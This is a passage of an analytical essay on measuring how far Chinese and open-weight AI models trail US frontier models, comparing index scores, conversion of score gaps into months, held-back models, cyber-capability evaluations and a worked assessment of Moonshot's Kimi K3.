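| CAISI index, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 ± 40 |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 ± 5 |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19 ± 5 |
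| Arena text ratings, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Kimi K3 | 39 ± 11 |

All four rows put a US model ahead of a Chinese one by more than chance would explain. Every frontier model on ECI since 2023 has also been American. In spring, Artificial Analysis and CAISI both ranked GPT-5.5 first. By autumn, no single company led on every measure. Anthropic led on Artificial Analysis' tests, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in Arena's votes. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, came second on Arena, 13 rating points above Opus 5.5, but was 8 index points below Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' tests.

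The indices also differ on whether the US lead over China is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May that it was growing on CAISI's index but roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's. The two indices use different tests, and their units may add to the difference. If two models go from 50% and 40% to 90% and 80%, the gap stays at 10 percentage points, but the ratio of their odds rises from 1.5 to 2.25. An average of scores would then show a constant lead, while an index based on odds would show a growing one.

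*Frontier Lag* (2026) offers a wider check on how much the choice of scale matters. It measures how far the AI models tested in academic papers were behind the best models, using ECI, Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index in turn. Two of its main findings had the same direction on all three scales. But the cut-offs for a large gap differed: 12 points on ECI marked the same share of papers as about 95 on Arena and 5 on Artificial Analysis.

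## How to turn a gap into months, and what release dates leave out

Converting a score gap into months gives it a common unit across indexes, since the size of a point varies from one index to another. Analysts calculate this lag in two ways, which can differ by several months even from the same scores.

### Two methods, worked on the same scores

In the first method, matching, the analyst finds the date when the leading side first reached the follower's score and counts the months from then to the follower's release. In the second, division, the analyst divides the score gap by the leading side's rate of progress.

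Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models provides the numbers for both. The scores are points on its combined index, the ECI.

| Model | Country | Score | Interval | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | US | 144.0 | 141.8–146.1 | 9 April 2025 |
| o3 | US | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 | 16 April 2025 |
| Grok 4 | US | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 | 18 November 2025 |
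| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 | 1 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 | 11 December 2025 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell just short of that score, and o3 passed it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek released its model 229 days later, so matching the models by score gives a lag of about seven and a half months.

One way to convert a score gap into months is to divide it by the frontier's yearly gain. GPT-5.2 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7.4 points. If the US frontier gains 15 points a year, the lag is 7.4/15 of a year, or about six months.

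That rate holds over two years but not over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points by definition. GPT-5.5, released 22 months later, has 158.2 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026, a gain of 15.3 points a year. But the frontier gained 17.7 points a year up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and only 11.6 a year from then to GPT-5.5. A gap of 7.4 points would be five months at the faster rate and nearly eight at the slower one.

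The estimate also depends on which model is treated as the leader. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 and was 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. At 15 points a year, that lead equals seven and a half months, the same as the result from matching.

The two methods also give different results when the leader releases a much better model. The lag by division jumps along with the score gap, but the lag by matching stays the same, because the release doesn't change the date on which the leader passed the follower's level. Matching therefore shows how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and it can't predict how long the follower will need to reach the level of the leader's newest model.

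A lag measured by matching scores grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had achieved a higher score. By 28 May, with no better open-weight model in the data, the lag was over six months. An estimate made on the follower's release day therefore gives the shortest lag, while Epoch AI's average over every day also counts the time between releases.

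### How far the uncertainty reaches

If DeepSeek-V3.2's true score were 147.2, the top of its interval, Grok 4 would be the first US model to have reached it, and the lag would be under five months. If it were 141.0, the bottom of the interval, the first would be o3-mini, from January 2025, or an earlier model, and the lag would be at least ten months. This calculation still treats the US scores as exact.

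Dividing the gap by the monthly rate of progress gives a similar spread. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 7.4-point gap could be from 3.3 to 13.7 points, or about 3 to 11 months. The true range is probably narrower, because both scores come from one calculation and their errors tend to rise and fall together.

A small revision to the scores can change the answer just as much. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5.2 has 153.7 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 146.5. The gap has hardly changed, so division still gives about six months. But the lag by matching falls from seven and a half months to less than four. When Epoch AI compares the US and China, it counts scores within one point of each other as equal, and o3 (147.3) and Grok 4 (147.4) are now both within a point of DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 therefore becomes the first US model more than a point ahead.

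| Assumption | Lag of DeepSeek-V3.2 in months |
|---|---|
| Matching, from o3's release | 7.5 |
| Matching, DeepSeek-V3.2 at the top of its interval | 4.8 |
| Matching, DeepSeek-V3.2 at the bottom of its interval | at least 10 |
| Matching, revised scores and one-point tolerance | 3.8 |
| Matching, from o3's announcement | 11.4 |
| Division, from GPT-5.2 | 5.9 |
| Division, from Gemini 3 Pro | 7.5 |

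A single pair of models therefore supports an estimate like "roughly four to ten months behind". A figure with a decimal place would depend more on the rule chosen to convert the score gap into months than on the models.

### Announcement dates and release dates

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Counting from the announcement rather than the release raises DeepSeek-V3.2's lag behind o3 from seven and a half months to more than eleven.

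The release date shows when the public could use a model, while the announcement date is closer to when the developer had one. But o3's ECI score of 146.8 belongs to the version released in April, not the one OpenAI had tested in December. Nobody knows what the December version would have scored, so the eleven-month figure combines the December version's date with the April version's score.

An analyst has to use the same kind of date for both models. DeepSeek announced and released V3.2 on the same day, so choosing between announcement and release dates affects only o3 here. In other cases the choice changes both dates. xAI, for example, announced Grok 3 in February 2025 and offered it to developers in April.

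### Why a constant lag can come with a changing gap

Suppose two developers each gain 200 points of ability on the chess-like scale every six months, with the follower always six months behind. The table shows how they would score on one fixed test.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in percentage points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 24% | 26 | 6 |
| 12 | 76% | 50% | 26 | 6 |
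| 18 | 91% | 76% | 15 | 6 |
| 24 | 97% | 91% | 6 | 6 |

Saturation cuts the score gap by three-quarters between months 12 and 24, yet the follower has not gained a day.

On an index without a ceiling, the score gap can grow while the lag stays the same if progress speeds up. A six-month lag is a gap of 4 points when the leader gains 8 points a year, and 8 points when the leader gains 16. A growing or shrinking gap therefore doesn't show whether the lag has changed unless the analyst also knows how fast the leader is improving.

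### The main estimates

Besides Epoch AI and CAISI, several others published lag estimates in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model.

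| Source | Follower | Ability | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | General | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | Reasoning and agent tasks | April 2026 | 3–6 |
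| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | May 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | July 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | Summer 2026 | 4–7, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | December 2026 | 6 |

Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days, the shortest for a single model. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same model was 18 or 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which had only come out in November. The lag can be short even when the gap is large because matching doesn't count the leader's latest jump.

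### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For China, Epoch AI required a score within one point of the leader's. For open-weight models, it required only that the leader's advantage not be statistically significant. That rule is looser because ECI intervals are several points wide, so a model can score clearly lower and still count as caught up.

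Epoch AI reports that the average lag in its 2026 estimate rises from four months to six under the stricter rule, which requires an open-weight model to score higher than the closed model. The average gap over the same period was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which at 15 points a year is 6.4 months and so supports the longer figure. The widely quoted four months is better read as the shortest lag consistent with the data.

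The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so four lies well inside it. Epoch AI also changed its calculation, from averaging over levels of capability for the 2025 figure to averaging over days for the 2026 one.

Open-weight models and Chinese models are also different groups, because some open-weight models are American. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. No Chinese model was comparable then. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, and that lag is the top of the range for China.

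DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight on CAISI's, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's own technical paper compared V4's reasoning and agent abilities with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were four to five months old, and put the lag at three to six months. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so the two-month figure is hard to defend.

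The age of the tests also matters when a comparison spans several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all historical models on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. If the test is old, the follower seems to catch up too early because both sides score near the ceiling. Older leaders score near zero on a new test, so the follower's score can't be matched to the date when a leader reached it.

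If the best trailing model has no score, the estimated lag comes out too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had no ECI score in Epoch AI's May data, although CAISI considered it the best Chinese model so far. Epoch AI warned of the same problem in 2025 with open-weight models that it could not yet score.

### Cybersecurity as a separate case

AISI measured hacking skills in two ways. One used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, and each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

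AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the longer lag on the ranges as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.) But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain work on long tasks.

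Clark also reads AISI's chart of narrow tasks as placing DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If so, V4 Pro's lag is five months when measured from the release of Opus 4.5, which ranked above it, and eight and a half months when measured from GPT-5, the most recent frontier model it had overtaken. Frontier performance rises in steps as new models are released, so estimates of a lag always have some uncertainty of this kind.

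AISI let every model process up to the same amount of text, but the costs differed. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could give the cheaper models many more attempts, which would shorten the practical lag. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's figure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not made that jump, because the model was available by August and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from February or earlier. Cyber estimates can also rest on very few tasks. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider interval than other models because that model's cyber score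 came from a single test of 41 tasks.

### Whether the US lead over China is growing

In its May evaluation, CAISI drew a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the lines diverged. The Decoder objected that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggested that the agency probably has a political agenda. CAISI's written claim is weaker than what its chart seems to show. The agency wrote that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag.

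The slopes are hard to trust because each line is based on only a few models, and the newest one strongly affects its direction. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only 11 weeks earlier. A chart drawn in early April would have had a flatter US line.

In July, CAISI fitted the lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, when frontier models began to reason before answering. It also drew a band around each line. Any straight line that leaves the band is incompatible with the data at the 95% level, so if a reader can draw two parallel lines, one inside each band, the chart does not rule out a constant gap.

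*US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes, finds no widening even in the May chart, with similar slopes and a Chinese lag of six to nine months. This evidence is weak because the notes estimate values from the chart by eye. They put Opus 4.6 at about 1,100 points, while CAISI gives 999. They also date GPT-4o four months too early, which makes the US line look flatter than it was.

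CAISI's own matches are more informative, and in them the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, two months later. The lags in AISI's cyber evaluations also shortened between 2025 and 2026. The gap may well have grown in points on CAISI's scale, but there is no good evidence that it had grown in months by mid-2026.

All these figures use models that outsiders could test. The Council on Foreign Relations considers the public lag of about seven months plausible but says the actual gap may be widening.

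### Models that only some people can use

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. Mythos Preview's scores therefore show what a comparison limited to public models leaves out. The table compares it with the better of two public US models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Best public US model | Difference | GLM-5.2 |
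|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 (GPT-5.5) | +16.5 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | −4.9 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 (GPT-5.5) | +2.1 | 41.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.6 | 87.1 (Opus 4.8) | +2.5 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience | 83.0 | 79.5 (Opus 4.8) | +3.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.9 | 95.5 (GPT-5.5) | −2.6 | 91.4 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 99.5 | 100.0 (GPT-5.5) | −0.5 | 98.6 |
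| PUMaC 2024 | 97.7 | 97.3 (Opus 4.8) | +0.4 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.0 | 98.7 (GPT-5.5) | −3.7 | 97.8 |

Only the ExploitBench difference, 16.5 ± 3 points, is larger than chance would explain. So by July, leaving out Mythos Preview made almost no difference in science, mathematics or ordinary software work. But it roughly halved the apparent US lead over GLM-5.2 in building attacks, and put OpenAI first there instead of Anthropic.

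The omission mattered more in April. Mythos Preview scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model from February, on both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a public model with most of that advantage. When a model is restricted, public release dates can therefore miss a large lead for a few weeks and a smaller one for months.

A lag found by matching scores is slow to reflect a model like Mythos Preview. Adding Mythos Preview to the data leaves GLM-5.2's lag at six months, because the US frontier had already passed GLM-5.2's level in December. The effect appears when an open-weight model reaches Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench. An analyst who counts only public models will then measure from the first public model with that score and get a lag that is too short. Dividing the score gap by the rate of progress shows the effect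 immediately, because the calculation uses the leader's current score.

### Shelved and internal models

Some models never reach users, even selected ones. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

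If GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, public tables understated OpenAI's position until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, so a small improvement would have been enough to put OpenAI ahead. But GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved without published scores, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have come first. It is also debatable whether a model that a company considers unfit to release should count toward its position.

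Internal models raise the same problem more generally. Epoch AI's May data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score, so it cannot affect the US frontier. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the lag of open-weight models, because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The size of the error depends on how long each side keeps a model before releasing it:

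lag between internal models = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If a Chinese laboratory releases a model seven months after a US laboratory releases a comparable one, the public lag is seven months. If the US laboratory held its model for four months before release, as OpenAI did with o3 after announcing it, and the Chinese laboratory held its model for one month, the internal lag is ten months (7 + 4 − 1). The public lag equals the internal lag when both laboratories hold their models equally long, and overstates it when the Chinese laboratory holds its model longer.

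Outsiders seldom know how long US or Chinese companies hold models before releasing them. Chinese companies also have reasons to hold models back, so the existence of secret US models does not by itself prove that the US lead is larger than it looks. The case for a larger lead rests on the known examples of held-back models, such as o3 and Mythos Preview, which come from US companies. But the press also follows those companies' plans and safety decisions most closely.

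Which date to use depends on who needs it. A company buying a model needs the public release date, because it cannot use the model before then. Someone studying which laboratory is closest to automating its own research needs the internal date, and usually has to guess it. For the cyber defenders whom AISI addresses, the useful interval starts when they get access to a restricted model and ends when anyone can download an equally capable one. For organisations with access to Mythos Preview, that interval began in April 2026.

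## A worked reading: how far Kimi K3 was behind the leading US models

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let anyone download it 11 days later. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's "commanding lead" in AI was gone. But within a week of the release, the British and American government testing institutes found K3 far behind US models at building cyberattacks.

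Moonshot AI's own claim was weaker than the headline. The company wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It made a stronger claim about one skill, speeding up programs for graphics chips, where it said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) quoted both phrases as if they described the model in general.

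### The evidence and six questions about it

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted K3's wins on the 35 tests Moonshot published at launch. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives ratings for front-end coding from Arena's web development leaderboard. The Arena text result comes from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the index scores, and later the results of AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office projects. The cyber results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

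| Evidence | Date | Unit | K3 | Rival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 tests | 16 July | Tests on which K3 scored higher | 12, 19 and 30 | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | scaling01 |
| Arena, front-end coding | July | Rating points | 1,678 | Fable 5: 1,634 | Neurohive |
| Arena, text | 16 July | Rank | Tied with GPT-5.6 Sol | Above Opus 4.8 | Axios |
| Artificial Analysis index | 17 July | Index points | 57 | Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | Artificial Analysis |
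| AA-Briefcase | 21 July | Rating points | 1,543 | Fable 5: 1,574 | Artificial Analysis |
| ExploitBench | 23 July | Score in per cent | 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average | UK AISI and CAISI |

The next table puts the same questions to each row.

| Evidence | Larger than chance? | Saturated? | Open to contamination? | Who chose the test? | Equal effort and cost? | Ability covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
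| Moonshot's 35 tests | Only against Opus 4.8 | Several tests | Yes, most are public | Moonshot | Mostly maximum effort; safeguards hampered Fable 5 | Coding, agent tasks, images |
| Arena, front-end coding | Probably | No | No answer key | Arena | Costs differ | Building web pages |
| Arena, text | Not against GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No answer key | Arena | Costs differ | Everyday chat |
| Artificial Analysis index | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Artificial Analysis | Cost close to GPT-5.6 Sol's | Mostly coding and agent tasks |
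| AA-Briefcase | Unclear | No | No, private | Artificial Analysis | K3 took 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 | Office projects |
| ExploitBench | Yes | No | Yes, public | UK AISI and CAISI | US safeguards switched off | Building attacks |

### Moonshot's own tests

Counting wins gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 7, but the counts are still somewhat informative. If two models were equally good and the 35 tests were independent, a split at least as wide as Fable 5's 23–12 would happen about 9% of the time, so its advantage could be luck. The 19–16 split with GPT-5.6 Sol is close to even, while a split as wide as the 30–5 one with Opus 4.8 would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Many of the tests cover similar skills, so the real odds of a lopsided split are somewhat higher.

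Moonshot's later results table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, covers 45 tests and gives the conditions for many of them. At least eight of K3's leads over Fable 5 are under 2 percentage points. On the science test GPQA Diamond, K3 scored 93.5% and Fable 5 scored 92.6%, a difference of about two questions out of 198.

Some of the near-ties disappear on harder tests. K3 and Fable 5 scored 84.8% and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen. On its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, they scored 58.3% and 66.1%. Fable 5's odds of success were 1.02 times K3's on the first test and 1.4 times on the second, so the gap didn't widen only because scores further from 100% leave more room for a difference. K3 also trailed by 5 points on the physics test CritPt, where both models scored below 30%.

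K3's lead on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding projects, is one of its largest, at 42% to 35%, but it is doubtful for another reason. Fable 5's safeguards hand some requests to a weaker model, which Moonshot calls a fallback, and this happened on 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 also trailed the older Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon and on Agents' Last Exam, where the leaderboard marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. K3's leads on these two tests show how the products customers could buy compare, but they are poor evidence about the underlying models.

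Moonshot usually ran K3 in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, and rivals in other scaffolds. This probably helped K3 very little. K3 scored 67.5% on the coding test DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3% with the official leaderboard's scaffold. On one of Moonshot's in-house tests, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's scaffold than with Kimi Code.

The choice of tests matters more. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 launch tests covered images or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. Read narrowly, the results support the claim that K3 did better than Opus 4.8 on the kinds of coding, agent and image tasks that Moonshot chose. They don't put K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.

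### The Arena votes

K3's 44-point lead in front-end coding corresponds to winning 56% of votes against Fable 5. Even if each rating rested on only 1,000 votes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. But early ratings tend to fall, especially when a developer has tried several versions. The row supports the claim that in July, Arena's voters slightly preferred K3's web pages to Fable 5's. By 30 November, the best US model was 70 points ahead of the best Chinese one on this leaderboard.

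The text result was weaker evidence that the US lead had vanished. Axios cited the fact that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. The other Axios article warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability.

The late-November standings published by IT之家 are more certain because they include later votes. In them, Fable 5 led K3 by 16 ± 6 points. That lead exceeds the margin of error but corresponds to a win rate of only 52%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, five months before K3, led it by 15 points. For everyday chat, then, K3 was slightly less popular than several US models.

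### The Artificial Analysis results

A 3-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is hard to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two models is up to about 5 points in the October version and was probably similar in July's. Artificial Analysis (2026) described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, so higher spending does not explain its score.

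scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness instead of general capability. That is a fair description of what the row can support: K3 was within a few points of the best public US models on a mixture weighted towards practical work.

AA-Briefcase is the best evidence that K3's strength went beyond familiar public tests. Its tasks are private and require making spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from large collections of files. If its ratings work like Arena's, Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with K3. K3 met 51% of the test's marking criteria and Fable 5 met 56%. If the two models did different tasks, each would need to do about 760 independent ones to rule out chance for a difference of that size. They would need fewer if both did the same tasks.

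K3's 196-point lead over Opus 4.8 on this test is much clearer and corresponds to a 76% win rate. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 averaged 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, and cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8. The row supports the claim that K3, given enough time, did private office projects much better than Opus 4.8, a US flagship from seven weeks earlier, and nearly as well as Fable 5.

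### The cyber assessment

Across 41 tasks, ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Even if the two scores came from separate samples of tasks scored as pass or fail, the margin of error on the 44-point gap would be only about 19 points. The highest stage is reached when the model runs its own code on the target. K3 never reached it, whereas the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

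Converted to the same chess-like scale, the ExploitBench gap is about 330 points, ten times the AA-Briefcase gap. (The figure is approximate because ExploitBench gives partial credit.)

The apparent size of the gap depends on which US models are behind the 76.2% average. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) calls them "unnamed". In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 from the same month, the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and the public GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Either the joint assessment included stronger models than these or it ran the test differently. GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the joint assessment, so the conditions may have changed a little. K3 would trail Mythos Preview's earlier score by 25 points and GPT-5.5's by 8.5, compared with 44 points behind the US average.

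K3 also trailed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports no verified solutions by K3 on the company's hardest set of tasks, although K3 got further than GLM-5.2 had.

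The cyber row therefore firmly supports the narrow claim that K3 was well behind the best US models at building attacks and ahead of every open-weight model the two institutes had tested.

### What the July evidence adds up to

In much of coding and office work, K3 had caught up with public US models that were about seven weeks old. It had not caught up with Fable 5 in every area, and it was far behind in offensive cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, published four days after the release. He called K3 a very good model and warned readers against judging it only by its relative strengths.

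scaling01 converted two indices into months, and the lag on the second is two to four times as long as on the first:

| Index | K3 fell between | Lag by matching | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (own estimate) | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The second row comes from a provisional calculation that combines Epoch AI's early results with some of Moonshot's. In it, K3 scores 155.5 points, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, and Fable 5 scores 160. One reason for the longer lag is that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

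The strongest claim these figures justify is that Kimi K3 was about one to six months behind the leading US models, depending on the ability. Even the shortest estimate leaves a US lead, so "erased" is too strong a word, though the evidence supports the view that the lead in ordinary coding and office work had become very short. According to Fortune, analysts had not expected a Chinese model at Fable 5's level until early 2027.

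### Whether the cyber tests were representative and fair

A model can be weak at attacking software and strong at most other things, so the cyber result is not a measure of general ability. When AISI published its earlier results on open-weight models, it warned against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber, and placed the model near GPT-5.2 based on this wider set of tests.

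The cyber result still matters, because the assessment tested something Moonshot's launch table left out. K3's weakness on FrontierMath also suggests that cybersecurity was not the only area where it was further behind than the headline scores implied.

There are good reasons to think K3 could have done better. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. AISI had acknowledged that its usual set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. The network test also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). That limit could hurt K3 more than its rivals if K3 needs more turns there too, as it did on AA-Briefcase, where it took 83 turns per task and Fable 5 took 67.

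The institutes also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because refusals would hide what the models can do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals do not explain its low score. But the comparison overstates the advantage an ordinary customer would get from using the US models instead of K3, because customers get the US models with their safeguards on.

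More generous testing might well have shortened K3's lag, but it probably wouldn't have eliminated it. AISI describes the usual bias as slight, and K3 would have had to more than double its ExploitBench score to catch up.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's best outputs and alleged that it had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. Axios reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with US models as training data. Neither article includes a reply from Moonshot. Both accusers have an interest, since Anthropic competes with Moonshot and the US government is defending its export controls.

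According to The Decoder, K3's uneven results support the allegation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would include few examples of how to build attacks. A model trained on those answers could match Claude at office tasks and coding but remain weak at building attacks, as K3 did.

The pattern fits the distillation allegation, but it would also appear if Moonshot had put less effort into offensive cybersecurity. Blocked requests cannot explain why K3 was weak at research mathematics, which Anthropic has no comparable reason to block. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, which left time to use its outputs in the last stage of K3's training but hardly any in the first and longest stage. Outputs from older Claude models could have played a larger part. The public evidence does not settle whether distillation took place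 or how much it helped.

If it did help, K3 would be no less capable than its scores indicate, and a company choosing a model could ignore the question. The forecast would change, however, because a developer that learns from a rival's outputs has to wait for the rival to release something. If it needs two months to collect outputs and train on them, it trails the rival's released models by at least two months. If the rival also keeps each new model internal for four months before release, the lag between the two laboratories' best models is at least six months. Such a developer can stay close behind for years, but it can't take the lead by this method.

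A distilled model can still overtake its teacher on particular skills, because its developer can also let it practise on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and keep whatever works. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 took first place with 53% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of tasks across business software. Copying Fable 5's answers alone would not easily produce a score above Fable 5's. More first places like this on private tests would weaken the case that Moonshot can only follow.

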